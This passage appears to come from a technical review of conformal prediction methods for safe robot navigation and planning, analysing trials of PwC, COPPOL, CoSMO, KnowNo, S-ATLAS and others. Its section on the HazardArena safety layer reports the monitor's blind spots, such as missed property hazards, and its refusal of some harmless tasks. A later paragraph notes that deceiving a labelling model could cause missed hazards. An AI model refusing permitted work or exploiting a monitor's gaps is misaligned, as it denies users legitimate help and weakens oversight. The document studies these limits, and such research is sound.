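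The physical trials used a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized robot, with a depth camera and a computer on its back. The room was again 8 m by 8 m, now with four to eight chairs of kinds absent from training and calibration. A motion-capture system recorded the true positions. Mei and colleagues arranged 30 layouts, including some with narrow passages and some with hidden goals, and ran PwC and CP-avg once in each. They calibrated both methods in simulation and relied on depth data, which differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do.

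At an average speed of 0.4 m/s, the robot with PwC avoided collisions in 90% of layouts. With CP-avg, it hit a chair in half of the layouts and had a misdetection in all of them. Mei and colleagues report that PwC reduced misdetections by 93.3%, which leaves them in about two of the 30 layouts. PwC had three collisions, so at least one probably happened with a correct map and had another cause, such as the robot drifting from its planned path. The proof assumes that the robot knows its own position, and the planner allows for only a limited amount of movement error.

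Three collisions in 30 runs are consistent with the 15% limit but do not confirm it, because the 95% confidence interval for the true collision rate runs from about 2% to 27%. The test also departed from the conditions of the proof, since the calibration rooms held at most five chairs and some of the physical rooms held eight. The comparison with CP-avg is stronger evidence, because the difference is large and both methods were tested on the same layouts.

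The drawback was clearest in the narrow passages. Some were about 1.8 m wide, and PwC left the robot roughly 0.4 m of that to use. The robot got through them in the trials, but PwC would have treated a slightly narrower gap as closed until a better view let it mark more floor as free.

In 15 more layouts the robot averaged 1.5 m/s, and a typical run took about 8 seconds instead of 28. With PwC it collided in 20% of runs and reached the goal in 53.3%, and in about four runs it did neither. With CP-avg it collided in 66.7% and reached the goal in 33.3%. Mei and colleagues describe the loss of safety as insignificant. PwC's three collisions in 15 runs exceed the 15% limit, although a robot with a true collision rate of exactly 15% would have three or more collisions in 15 runs about 40% of the time. The cause of the extra collisions is unknown because Mei and colleagues did not record misdetections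 at this speed, since the logging slowed the robot.

### Calibrated hazard maps for a learned planner

PwC does not let the planner enter any place that might be occupied. In *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) give a calibrated map to a planner that learns by trial and error. Their method, COPPOL, plans a rover's route across terrain shown in satellite images. One set of images shows craters on the Moon and the other shows bodies of water on Earth.

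A neural network gives each pixel a probability of being hazardous, and software marks every pixel above a cut-off. Calibration chooses the cut-off with conformal risk control, a relative of split conformal prediction that limits an average loss instead of the rate of wrong sets. The loss is the share of an image's truly hazardous pixels that the map leaves unmarked. With N calibration images and an average loss of R at a given cut-off, the method takes the least cautious cut-off for which

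N/(N+1) · R + 1/(N+1) ≤ α.

With 99 images and α = 0.1, the average share of hazardous pixels missed in calibration must be at most 9.1%. The expected share missed in a new image is then at most 10%, if that image is exchangeable with the calibration images. This guarantee is weaker than PwC's, because a map that marks 90% of the hazardous pixels may still miss an entire small crater.

Bethell and colleagues compared the uncalibrated network, the same network with Monte Carlo dropout (several runs with random parts of the network switched off), and two calibrated versions, one of which, MC-CP, combines dropout with conformal prediction.

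| Method | Crater pixels marked | Marked pixels that were craters | Water pixels marked | Marked pixels that were water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated network | 10.4% | 44.6% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.2% | 48.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Conformal risk control | 43.0% | 26.6% | 98.7% | 86.0% |
| MC-CP | 69.3% | 25.7% | 99.7% | 72.9% |

On the lunar images, calibration increased the number of crater pixels detected by a factor of four to six, but roughly three out of four marked pixels were safe ground. Even the more cautious version missed almost a third of the crater area. The paper does not state which α it used, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the guarantee held.

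The learning agent moves one pixel at a time in four directions. It earns a point for each step towards the goal and loses one for each step away from it or into marked ground. The penalty discourages the agent from entering marked ground but does not prevent it, so the guarantee on the map does not extend to the route. In one of the lunar environments, agents with the uncalibrated maps spent about a third of their training time inside real craters. With conformal risk control this fell to a fifth, and with MC-CP it was often close to zero. The average distance to the nearest crater rose from about 6 pixels to about 8, less than the two- to threefold increase claimed in the paper's introduction.

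All four methods reached the goal almost every time after about 40,000 training steps. Bethell and colleagues conclude that the added caution reduces efficiency only slightly, which is plausible for these maps because there was evidently always a way around. But they don't report path lengths, and success rates near 100% don't show whether the robot took detours. On terrain with a single narrow crossing, a map that marks three safe pixels as dangerous for every one it marks correctly could block the only route.

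The rover's movements cannot change the satellite image, so closed-loop shift does not arise, though it would if the rover mapped the ground with its own camera. The paper also claims robustness to distribution shift, but its test adds random noise to the distances that the agent receives, after calibration has produced the map. The images stay the same, so the test does not show whether the calibrated cut-off would hold in different light or on different terrain.

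### Forecasts of falling objects

An obstacle that is harmless where it is now can become dangerous when it moves. In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026) consider a robot walking towards a loose ceiling fixture. The floor below is clear, but if the fixture falls, the robot may be too close to stop by the time it lands. Their simulated Go1 faced three kinds of hazard: a fixture that comes loose, a stack of blocks that a rolling ball knocks over, and falling dominoes.

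A vision-language model takes as input a short video clip and the measured motion of the objects. It estimates the interval in which the fixture will come loose, and a simple physical model computes the fall for up to 17 moments within that interval. For the stack and the dominoes, the vision-language model directly predicts their positions over the next 2.5 seconds.

Each calibration run gets a single score, the largest error in these predicted positions over all objects, observation times and future times, after scaling to account for errors growing with forecast length. A missing forecast makes the score infinite. With 1,000 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 951st smallest score. This threshold determines the size of a circle that should contain each object's true position, and the software enlarges the circle by the object's known size. A safety filter then checks whether the robot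 could still brake without entering any of the enlarged circles, and changes the robot's command as little as possible to preserve that ability.

The robot avoided every collision in 99.3% of 150 simulated episodes. The rate was 43.3% for a filter that had the same braking rule but used only the objects' current positions, and 20.0% for a simpler filter without the braking check. OmniVLA, a learned navigation model instructed to avoid obstacles, had a rate of 37.3%.

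Most of that difference comes from forecasting. Kim, Fradi and colleagues also ran their system without the conformal margin, and it was safe in 148 of 150 episodes (98.7%), compared with 149 with the margin. That one-episode difference could easily be chance. The test was also hard for the filters without forecasts, because a falling object entered their map only when its lowest point was 0.55 m above the ground. For an object dropped from 2.5 m, that leaves less than a tenth of a second to react.

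The trials do not measure how much this caution interferes with the robot's task, because an episode counts as safe even if the robot stops and never reaches its goal. A robot that never walked near anything loose would score well. The benchmark included harmless scenes, but Kim, Fradi and colleagues do not report how often the robot stopped in them, or give any overall completion rate or path length. In a separate trial with the ceiling fixture, the robot began braking 2.9 seconds before the fixture fell, stood almost still for about three seconds and then walked round the debris. In a trial with the stack, it reached its goal. The researchers chose these trials as illustrations, so the results do not show how often the robot completes its task.

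A filter that makes the robot brake early changes what its camera sees, and this closed-loop shift could invalidate the calibration. PwC would handle such a change by scoring every sampled viewpoint, but here the score covers only the moments of observation in the recorded runs. The guarantee also applies only to a list of objects fixed in advance and assumes that the robot's own movements do not set them in motion, so it does not cover a robot that brushes against the stack.

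### Moving obstacles and altered scenes

PwC's protection against closed-loop shift depends on nothing in the room moving. Once a patch of floor has looked free, the filter keeps it marked as free, even if a person later steps into it. A wider margin would not solve this, because someone walking at 1.4 m/s crosses 0.75 m in about half a second, and the robot in the slower physical trials replanned once a second. Mei and colleagues list the assumption of static obstacles as a limitation and leave people to future work.

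Work on crowds usually corrects the sets during use instead. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive conformal inference to estimate the uncertainty of pedestrians' predicted movements and trains a robot to account for it. The robot succeeded in 96.93% of runs in conditions like those of its training. Adaptive inference guarantees coverage only on average over the long run.

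None of these trials included a scene altered to mislead the perception system. PwC's proof treats sensor errors as part of the room, so it covers a glossy floor or a confusing chair as long as such things are as common in the calibration rooms as in new ones. An attacker who picks the room after calibration breaks that condition. If a printed pattern makes the detector miss a chair, the margin helps only where another box is close enough for 0.75 m to cover the gap. The filter makes the attack easier still, because a patch that looks free from one viewpoint stays free, so the pattern would need to work from only one point on the robot's route.

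## Trials with calibrated object labels

PwC enlarged every box by 0.75 m, whatever it contained. Many safety rules require a different distance for each kind of object, so a robot can do harm by misidentifying an object even when it knows exactly where the object is. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated wheeled robot rules of this type. It had to cross a 70 m by 25 m site and stay 4 m from people, 2 m from trucks, 1 m from cars and 0.5 m from trees. It knew its own position but not where the objects were.

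### A set of labels for each map cell

A neural network labels the pixels of each camera image, the depth data give their positions, and mapping software merges the results into a grid of one-metre cells. For every cell, the map holds a probability for each of five labels: person, car, truck, tree and free space. These probabilities depend on assumptions about the sensor that may be wrong, so Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrate them:

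1. Generate 50 simulated environments in which the true label of every cell is known.
2. In each one, build maps along ten routes between random start and goal points. At every step, for every cell measured so far, compute one minus the probability that the map gives to the true label.
3. Take the largest of these numbers as the environment's nonconformity score.
4. Apply split conformal prediction to the 50 scores. The resulting threshold determines every cell's prediction set in a new environment.

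Like PwC's room score, this takes the worst case over everything the robot might see, so one threshold covers all cells and steps together. The proof takes the worst case over every possible route, which the ten sampled routes approximate.

The planner then assigns each cell the label in its set that requires the largest distance, and looks for a path that respects all these distances. It adds one metre to each distance because an object may fill its whole cell. The robot stays 1.5 m from the centre of a cell with the set {tree}, and 5 m away if the set is {tree, person}. The robot takes one step, updates the map and plans again. If every set contains the true label, the path is safe, so the mission succeeds with probability at least 1 − α.

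Such caution can block every path to the goal. The robot then moves to a random spot near a cell that has more than one label, still keeping all the distances, because a view from another side may rule out some of the labels. The proof assumes that this exploration always opens a path eventually. For cases where it doesn't, Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest lowering the confidence level until a path appears. However, the proof does not cover a level chosen after looking at the map, and the robot would then take the most risk in the scenes where objects are hardest to identify.

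### The person behind the trees

Each simulated environment had nine trees, one car, one truck and one person, whom the generator tended to place near the trees. In one test, trees half hid the person, and the map's most likely label for the person's cell was "tree". A planner that relied on the most likely label kept the distance required for a tree, and the robot was already within 4 m of the person when the planner recognised them. A second comparison method used the map's probabilities without calibration and added labels, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reached 1 − α. Its set for this cell also contained only "tree". The calibrated set contained tree, person and free space, so the robot kept the full distance.

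The results from 61 test environments follow the same pattern. In the table, "fully covered" means that every prediction set contained the true label at every step of the run.

| Planner | Target | Maps fully covered | Missions completed safely | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated sets | 95% | 93.36% | 98.36% | 74.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 90% | 90.16% | 96.72% | 71.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 85% | 86.89% | 95.08% | 69.72 m |
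| Uncalibrated sets | 95% | 58.33% | 93.33% | 69.66 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 90% | 41.67% | 76.67% | 66.14 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 85% | 35% | 75% | 62.53 m |
| Most likely label | none | 10.17% | 65.57% | 48.91 m |

The robot completed 60 of 61 missions using calibrated label sets at the 95% setting, compared with 40 using only the most likely label, and it travelled 53% further. Its path was already 43% longer at the 85% setting, so most of the extra distance came from using sets, and raising the setting to 95% added only 5 m. Exploration made up 19% of the path at 95% and 11% at 85%.

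The benefit of calibration is clearer in the comparison with uncalibrated sets, though at the 95% setting the gap in completed missions is small enough to be chance. At lower settings, the uncalibrated planner completed about three missions in four, while the calibrated one stayed above 95%. The uncalibrated map set to 85% gave full coverage in only 35% of environments, so the setting is a poor guide to the risk.

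Missions succeeded more often than maps were correct because a wrong label matters only when the object is near the route and its true label requires more distance. Map coverage at the 95% setting was 93.36%, just below target, which is unremarkable with so few test environments. There were also only 50 calibration environments. Sundarsingh and colleagues tighten the threshold so that 90% of possible calibration batches would meet the target. With 50 scores, their formula picks the largest one, so a single odd environment could determine every set.

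The number of sampled routes mattered less than the theory suggests. With one route per environment instead of ten, map coverage at the 90% setting was still 90.33%, and the average path was 63.7 m instead of 71.7 m. Sundarsingh and colleagues warn that this may be particular to their test. Exploration is a more likely source of closed-loop shift. The calibration routes run between a start and a goal, while an exploring robot deliberately approaches whatever is ambiguous in the map.

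The researchers also changed the scenes without recalibrating. The new environments had one to ten randomly placed trees and were lit as at dawn or dusk instead of midday. At the 90% setting, map coverage fell from 90.16% to 80.33%, and completed missions fell from 96.72% to 93.44%. That is six more faulty maps and two more failed missions out of 61, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Most of the drop came from the trees rather than the light. The mission rate stayed above its target because the planner already had some margin.

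The team tested a physical robot, a Clearpath Jackal, using the calibration data from simulation and new distances of 1 m for trees and motorcycles, 1.25 m for cars and 1.5 m for people. The path length grew from 24.38 m at the 90% setting to 24.92 m at 95% and 25.78 m at 99%. These runs show how the robot's behaviour changes with the setting, but the team reported no success rates, and 50 environments are too few for a finite threshold at 99%.

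The guarantee applies only to cells that the sensor has measured at least once. The planner treats all other cells as free space, whereas PwC kept its robot out of them. A person completely hidden behind a truck therefore gets no prediction set, though a person half hidden by a tree does. For this reason, the proof assumes a sensor that covers all directions and detects every object within range. The simulated robot's camera had a 90° view, but Sundarsingh and colleagues saw no failures caused by this limit, perhaps because the objects did not move.

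### New hazards and delayed labels

The five labels in these trials were fixed in advance, but a robot in an unfamiliar home will meet objects that none of them cover. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that starts with an empty list of hazards and adds to it during use.

The usual nonconformity score can lose coverage as the label list grows, because softmax probabilities always add up to one. If "table" is the only label, it gets probability 1 whatever the image shows, so a table is always covered. Each new label takes some of that probability, and eventually the probability of "table" drops below the old cut-off even when the robot is looking at a table. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the list from one label to four, the coverage of a method with softmax scores and a fixed threshold fell from 100% to zero.

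CoSMO instead uses a vision-language model that converts image patches and words into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that a picture of a table is close to the word "table". The nonconformity score is the distance between the patch's embedding and the label's. Adding a new label such as "bathtub" doesn't change the distance between a patch and "table", so old scores and thresholds stay usable.

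As the robot moves, the software repeats these steps:

1. The robot stores an embedding for each map cell it sees, in a grid of 10 cm cells.
2. A stronger model on a remote server, or a person, supplies the true label and the required distance for each cell within 0.6 m of the robot. These answers arrive after a delay.
3. Any new label joins the list with its distance. Entries never change afterwards.
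4. The software scores the earlier scene by its worst cell and updates the threshold by adaptive conformal inference, so a missed label widens the later sets.
5. Each cell's set contains the listed labels within the threshold, and the planner keeps the largest distance that any of them requires.

Wang and colleagues quantify how much the delay weakens the guarantee. The long-run share of steps on which the robot breaks a distance rule is at most α + τΔ + 2ε, where τ is the delay in steps, Δ is the most that the distribution of scores can change in one step, and ε accounts for the dependence between neighbouring scenes. With α = 0.1, if answers arrive ten steps late and the distribution can shift by 0.01 per step, the bound doubles to 0.2 before ε is added. In tests on 330 simulated episodes, delays of up to 100 steps made no visible difference, and the share of episodes with a broken rule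 stayed between 10.0% and 10.9%. The threshold settled at about the same value for every delay, so the simulated homes probably did not vary enough to test the adaptation hard.

Besides a short delay, the guarantee requires the true label to be on the list already and the robot to be outside the required distance at each step. The second condition fails if "bathtub" is added to the list while the robot is standing next to a bathtub.

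### Semantic collisions in scanned homes

Wang and colleagues tested CoSMO in 2,195 episodes in Matterport3D, a collection of three-dimensional scans of real buildings. In each episode, the robot had to find a series of objects while staying at least 0.5 m from tables, 0.4 m from cabinets and chests of drawers, 0.3 m from showers and 0.2 m from television screens. Coming closer counted as a semantic collision and ended the episode, even if the robot touched nothing.

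The six conditions differed in how the robot treated obstacles. The geometry-only robot avoided obstacles without regard to what they were. The most-likely-label robot used only the best embedding match for each cell, and the uniform-margin robot kept 0.5 m from everything. CoSMO ran in three versions: the standard one, one that started with the complete list, and one that took its labels from the detector GroundingDINO instead of the dataset's annotations. The last column gives the remaining episodes, in which the robot neither reached its targets nor broke a rule.

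| Condition | Reached all targets | Semantic collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | 11.3% | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| Most likely label | 18.4% | 13.1% | 68.5% |
| Uniform margin | 8.7% | 8.9% | 82.4% |
| CoSMO | 13.8% | 9.8% | 76.4% |
| CoSMO, complete list from the start | 10.4% | 9.4% | 80.2% |
| CoSMO, labels from GroundingDINO | 16.5% | 10.5% | 73.0% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that CoSMO had 61.6% fewer semantic collisions than the geometry-only robot, a difference of 15.7 points. The most-likely-label robot achieved 12.4 points of that reduction without calibration, though some of this may reflect its different obstacle detector. Calibration and the sets account for the other 3.3 points.

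Compared with using the most likely label, CoSMO avoided about 72 semantic collisions but lost about 101 successful episodes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the collisions are, since passing 40 cm from a table is much less harmful than passing 3 m from a person who should have had 4 m. The results favour CoSMO more clearly over the uniform margin, which keeps the largest distance from everything. The uniform margin avoided about 20 more collisions than CoSMO but lost about 112 more successful episodes. Labels are useful here because they let the robot pass close to harmless things.

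All the success rates are low because the episodes are hard and breaking any rule ends them. Wang and colleagues found that on the 330-episode subset, the robot got stuck in about 44% of episodes with CoSMO. When all 21 kinds of object required 0.5 m, that share rose to 57.3%, while semantic collisions fell only from 10.3% to 9.1%. The results also depended heavily on how much space the robot had. In an open building, CoSMO reduced collisions from 12.5% to 7.5%, while success fell only from 14.5% to 14.0%. In a cramped one, collisions fell from 26.0% to 23.0% and success from 24.5% to 20.0%.

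In the same subset, the semantic collision rate did not fall steadily as the coverage target rose, although the target should control the trade-off. The rate was 9.1% at a target of 20%, 8.2% at 80% and 10.3% at 90%. If covering the true label were what prevented collisions, there should have been many more at the 20% target. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from taking the largest distance among several plausible labels, whatever the threshold. In the main test, CoSMO's 9.8% collision rate is close to its 10% error target only by coincidence, since the target applies to steps and the collision rate to whole episodes.

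Wang and colleagues then ran 30 trials with a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized robot, in two indoor scenes. Hazards included a teddy bear, a cat, a dog and a comic book, plus several superheroes in the second scene. The robot looked for a chair, and GroundingDINO supplied labels within about half a second. The robot reached the chair in 14 trials, had a semantic collision in five and did neither in 11. The most likely label was right for 58.06% of obstacles, and the prediction sets contained the true label 90.73% of the time.

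That coverage figure is limited evidence that the sets made up for a poor classifier, because the update rule pushes agreement with the labelling model towards 90% whether or not that model is right. If GroundingDINO also supplied the "true" labels used to calculate coverage, a result near 90% was almost certain. The physical trials had no comparison method for navigation, so they do not show whether the sets prevented any collisions.

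### Empty sets and unlisted hazards

When no label on the list is close enough to a cell's embedding, the prediction set is empty. CoSMO then adds no safety margin and only avoids colliding with the object. This is the opposite of pessimistic planning, because the robot is least careful around the objects that least resemble those on its list. For example, it could give an unfamiliar space heater less room than a table.

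Wang and colleagues tested the alternative of keeping the robot 0.2 m or 0.5 m from cells with empty sets. Semantic collisions ranged from 9.4% to 12.1% across these variants with no trend, and at most 2 of 31 collisions in any setting happened before the hazard's label was on the list, so the rule hardly mattered in this benchmark. But the benchmark was an easy test of the rule because the hazards were five common kinds of furniture and fittings, which the labeller reported as soon as the robot came near them, or 50 steps later. A dangerous object that the robot meets once a year would be unlisted in a much larger share of its encounters.

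A larger margin for empty sets would also extend the proof. If the robot keeps at least the greatest distance that any object could require, every cell with an empty set is safe. But someone would have to choose that distance for objects nobody has thought of, and the robot would get stuck more often. The larger margin also does not help when an unlisted object resembles a listed one. If the heater's embedding is close to "cabinet", the set is {cabinet}, and the robot keeps the cabinet's distance with no sign that anything is wrong.

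Sundarsingh's planner has the same gap in a simpler form. Its map could only show a dog on the site as a person, car, truck, tree or free space, so no set could contain the true label. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much such missing labels can reduce coverage. If p is the probability that the next object's label never occurred in the calibration data, ordinary coverage can fall from 1 − α to 1 − α − p, and it can never exceed 1 − p. In the paper's example, the chance of a new label after 100 cases is one half, so sets designed for 90% coverage contain the true label at most half the time.

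Xie and colleagues let a prediction set include a "joker", a symbol that stands for any label not seen before. A statistical test decides when the joker belongs in the set. The method is related to the Good–Turing estimator, which estimates the chance of something new from the share of cases whose label has occurred exactly once. If 25 of 500 calibration objects have a label that no other object shares, the estimated chance that the next object has a new label is about 5%. A planner could treat the joker as the most dangerous possibility and so act cautiously around unfamiliar objects. Xie and colleagues did not test the method on a robot, and their guarantee requires exchangeability, which a moving robot breaks.

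### The labeller as a source of error

CoSMO's guarantee assumes that the stronger model's labels are correct, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their main evidence that label errors do little harm is the GroundingDINO condition, in which semantic collisions rose only from 9.8% to 10.5%. The robot also reached its targets more often in that condition, 16.5% of the time against 13.8% with perfect labels. A labeller that overlooks hazards would produce both effects, because hazards missing from the list do not restrict where the robot can move.

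The smaller test, on a 330-episode subset with a coverage target of 80%, is less reassuring. Semantic collisions rose from 8.2% with correct labels to 13.0% with GroundingDINO's. Using the most likely label without calibration gave 12.4% on the same episodes. Wang and colleagues write that the GroundingDINO version still did better than the uncalibrated one, but their figures show it did slightly worse. The difference of two episodes means nothing by itself, but calibration no longer had any benefit with GroundingDINO's labels.

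Independent evidence casts doubt on this labeller. In *Conformal Prediction for Reliable Test-Time Uncertainty in Robotic Vision*, Liu and Mohanty applied split conformal prediction to GroundingDINO on KITTI, a set of images recorded from a car. Coverage was between 67% and 70% with a 90% target, and at most 73% with a 95% target. The same procedure came within about half a percentage point of 90% for a model that labels pixels. Liu and Mohanty attribute the detector's shortfall to its combined errors in placing and naming objects. Street scenes differ from living rooms, but a detector that misses its coverage target by this much is a weak substitute for ground-truth labels.

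The effect of wrong labels depends on their pattern. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (Xi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies adaptive conformal inference when a fixed share of labels is replaced at random. A random label usually fits the image badly, so the update rule counts a miss and widens the sets. The resulting coverage error persists however long the system runs. Coverage falls below target only in the rare case that the sets already contain most of the possible labels. On ImageNet, with 15% of labels wrong and a 90% target, coverage was off by 8.4 points and the average set had 171 of the 1,000 labels. A correction that uses the known noise rate reduced these figures to 0.2 points and 13 labels.

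Random errors therefore mostly make a robot less efficient. A real labeller's errors are unlikely to be random, and they may coincide with those of the robot's model. If both mistake a knife for a spatula, the score is low, the update rule records a success, and the sets get narrower while the knife goes unnoticed. The analysis by Xi and colleagues does not cover this case, and someone who can deceive the labelling model could cause such errors on purpose.

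### A safety layer with blind spots

Some systems skip the list of labels and distances and let a vision-language model judge each action as a whole. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested an uncalibrated safety layer of this kind. The benchmark is for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. It has 51 risky scenarios in simulation, each with harmless versions that require the same movement. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a hot stove in a risky scenario and on a tray in the harmless version.

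Pairing dangerous tasks with harmless twins makes it possible to distinguish a robot that refuses from one that is clumsy. Chen and colleagues trained four models only on harmless tasks and found that as the models got better at these, they also got better at the dangerous twins. In tests on a physical arm, dummies and disconnected power strips replaced real victims and live sockets. One model, π0, completed 46.0% of harmless tasks and 39.6% of dangerous ones over 100 trials per instruction. After further training on examples of refusal, it completed 47.4% of harmless tasks and 0.4% of dangerous ones.

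The safety layer leaves the robot's model unchanged. Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model, receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned interaction. It returns a risk score between 0 and 1 and a decision to allow or refuse. If it refuses, the arm holds still. Each answer takes about three seconds, so the software requests one at the start and a new one about every 20 control steps.

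The layer caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard and 93% of the dangers to people, but only about three quarters of the chemical and food hazards. It caught no hazards to property. The model gave an instruction to throw away valuables a risk score of 0.10 and allowed it. It also refused 33% of the harmless counterparts in the fire category and 22% in the personal category. Chen and colleagues conclude that the layer has the same blind spots as its underlying model.

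Calibrating the risk score would not easily fix this. The model gave the same score of 0.10 to a harmless object near an outlet, so a cut-off low enough to protect the valuables would also stop that action. Calibration on a mixture of hazards might not reveal the problem. If all seven categories were equally common, a layer that caught everything except property hazards would catch 86% overall and meet an 85% target. Calibrating separately for property hazards would reveal the problem, provided that category had been defined in advance.

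The valuables also show a limit of calibrated labels. The model's stated reason was that throwing them away did no harm, so a more accurate label would not have changed the decision. In the tests by Sundarsingh and colleagues, people write the rules, and calibration deals only with what each object is. CoSMO separates the two less fully, because its labeller supplies the required distances along with the labels. In the experiments, the distances came from a fixed table. A vision-language model used as the labeller could assign a distance of zero to a hazard it does not recognise as one, and the sets could then have perfect coverage without keeping the robot away from the hazard.

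The layer also depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. In a separate test, Qwen3-VL-32B caught 92% of unsafe scenes from text alone, 83% from text and image together, and 24% from the image alone. The image mainly helped by reducing false alarms, from 25% to 14%. In the kitchen example, the instruction asks for a spatula, and only the image could show that the object on the counter is a knife.

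## Trials in which the robot asks a person

In the trials described so far, the robot dealt with ambiguity on its own, by keeping further away or looking again. Neither helps when the instruction itself is ambiguous. If a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter and someone says "place the bowl in the microwave", even a perfect detector cannot identify which bowl they mean, and the metal one could start a fire. KnowNo, a planning method by Ren and colleagues, uses prediction sets to decide when the robot should ask.

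### From an instruction to a question

At each step, KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model receives a text that lists the objects in view, gives the instruction and shows a few worked examples from other scenes. It writes four different possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The software asks the same model which option is correct and records the probability it gives to each letter.
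3. Every option with a probability of at least 1 − q goes into the prediction set. The threshold q comes from split conformal prediction.
4. The robot acts on a single option and asks a person about several. The person picks one, states the missing action if the correct option is E, and stops the robot if the correct option is not in the set.

Suppose the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one. If the cut-off 1 − q is 0.30, the robot asks which bowl to use. If the cut-off is 0.40, the robot heats the plastic one without asking.

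The multiple-choice format makes the probabilities comparable because the model scores a single letter for each option. A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so long sentences tend to score lower than short ones, regardless of quality.

### One threshold for a whole task

To deal with closed-loop shift in tasks of several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks. A task's nonconformity score comes from the step at which the model was least sure of the correct option:

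score = 1 − min over t of f(x_t, y_t),

where f(x_t, y_t) is the probability that the model gives to the correct option y_t in situation x_t. If a three-step task has probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, its score is 0.6. In use, the robot applies the resulting threshold separately at every step. This works because the lowest probability in a sequence is above the cut-off exactly when all of them are. If the task's score is within the threshold, every step's set therefore contains the correct option.

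The proof also relies on the person's answers to help protect the guarantee from closed-loop shift. The engineers record each calibration step as it appears when all earlier steps were correct. The robot stays on such a path only if all its choices so far were correct, and when a set has several options, the person's answer keeps it on that path.

Labelling 400 multi-step examples took about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for single-step ones.

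### Success rates and help rates

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated arm that moved bowls and blocks. The instructions were vague about the object ("receptacle" for a bowl), the number ("a few blocks") or the place ("next to the green bowl"). Over 200 trials per setting, KnowNo came closer overall to the 85% target than the other methods did.

Simple Set, one of the methods compared with KnowNo, adds options in order of probability until their total probability reaches a chosen level. At some success levels, KnowNo's help rate (the share of steps or tasks in which the robot asks a person) was up to 24% lower than Simple Set's.

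Ren and colleagues ran two physical trials. In one, an arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's preferences, but the language model was given only some of them. In the other, a mobile robot handled bowls, drinks and rubbish in an office kitchen. The targets were 75% and 85% respectively. To make the help rates comparable, Ren and colleagues set Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation.

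| Trial | Method | Plan correct | Task completed | Average set size | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | none | 0% |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Office kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| Office kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | none | 0% |

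KnowNo asked fewer questions than Simple Set for the same quality of plan, but it still asked many. In the sorting task, the robot asked a person at least once in 92% of trials, although the target allowed one failure in four.

The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target, because its arm sometimes failed to carry out correct plans. Ren and colleagues assume in their proof that the robot can execute whatever the planner proposes, so the guarantee effectively covers only the plan.

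A weaker language model leads to more questions rather than more mistakes. With GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E over A and B, 87% of the kitchen plans were still correct, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. Ren and colleagues did not run these plans on the robot.

### The object list as a given

KnowNo calibrates the choice of action but takes the list of objects as given. Ren and colleagues call this their main limitation, since the guarantee relies on the assumption that the text fully describes the objects in the scene. They leave perception uncertainty to future work.

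In the kitchen example, the detector has listed the knife as a spatula, and the instruction asks for a spatula. The language model would give nearly all its probability to "hand over the spatula", so the set would have one option and the robot would not ask a person. The clear instruction makes the set small whether or not the label is right.

Engineers could in principle include the detector's errors in the calibration by collecting scenarios with the real detector and labeling each with the action that is correct in the actual room. When the detector lists a knife as a spatula, the correct option is E. The model gives E almost no probability, so the scenario counts toward the error allowance, as a missed object does. The guarantee would hold on average, but the robot would still hand over the knife without asking, because the text is the same as it would be for a real spatula.

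### Robots that consult each other first

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extended the method to teams of robots. In its planner, S-ATLAS, the robots choose actions in turn, and each robot's language model receives the choices made before it. Two robots with 28 possible actions each have 784 joint actions, but taking turns reduces this to two questions with 28 options each. The score of a mission again comes from the lowest probability of a correct action, now over all robots and steps.

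Wang and colleagues tested S-ATLAS on 110 simulated household missions with one to 15 robots. With GPT-3.5 and a 90% target, the plans were correct in 94.6% of missions and the robots needed help with 4.4% of their decisions. At a 95% target, those figures rose to 96.6% and 8.1%. The help rate depended more on the language model than on the target. At the 95% target, it was 15.6% with Llama 3-8b and 40% with the older Llama 2-7b.

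Taking turns also reduced the number of questions. In tests with two robots, Llama 3-8b and a 90% target, the help rate was 8%, compared with 30% for a planner that chose both robots' actions together.

In all these tests, uncertain robots asked a person right away. S-ATLAS can also have them seek help from their teammates first. A robot with several actions in its set picks a new random order for the team, and all the robots choose again in that order. If the uncertainty remains after a fixed number of new orders, the robot asks a person. Wang and colleagues tried one new order in each of five uncertain missions, and this resolved the uncertainty in two. In one of those two, a water bottle was inside a closed fridge, and the first robot's set contained both "go to the bottle" and "go to the fridge". When another robot chose first, its set contained only "go to the fridge".

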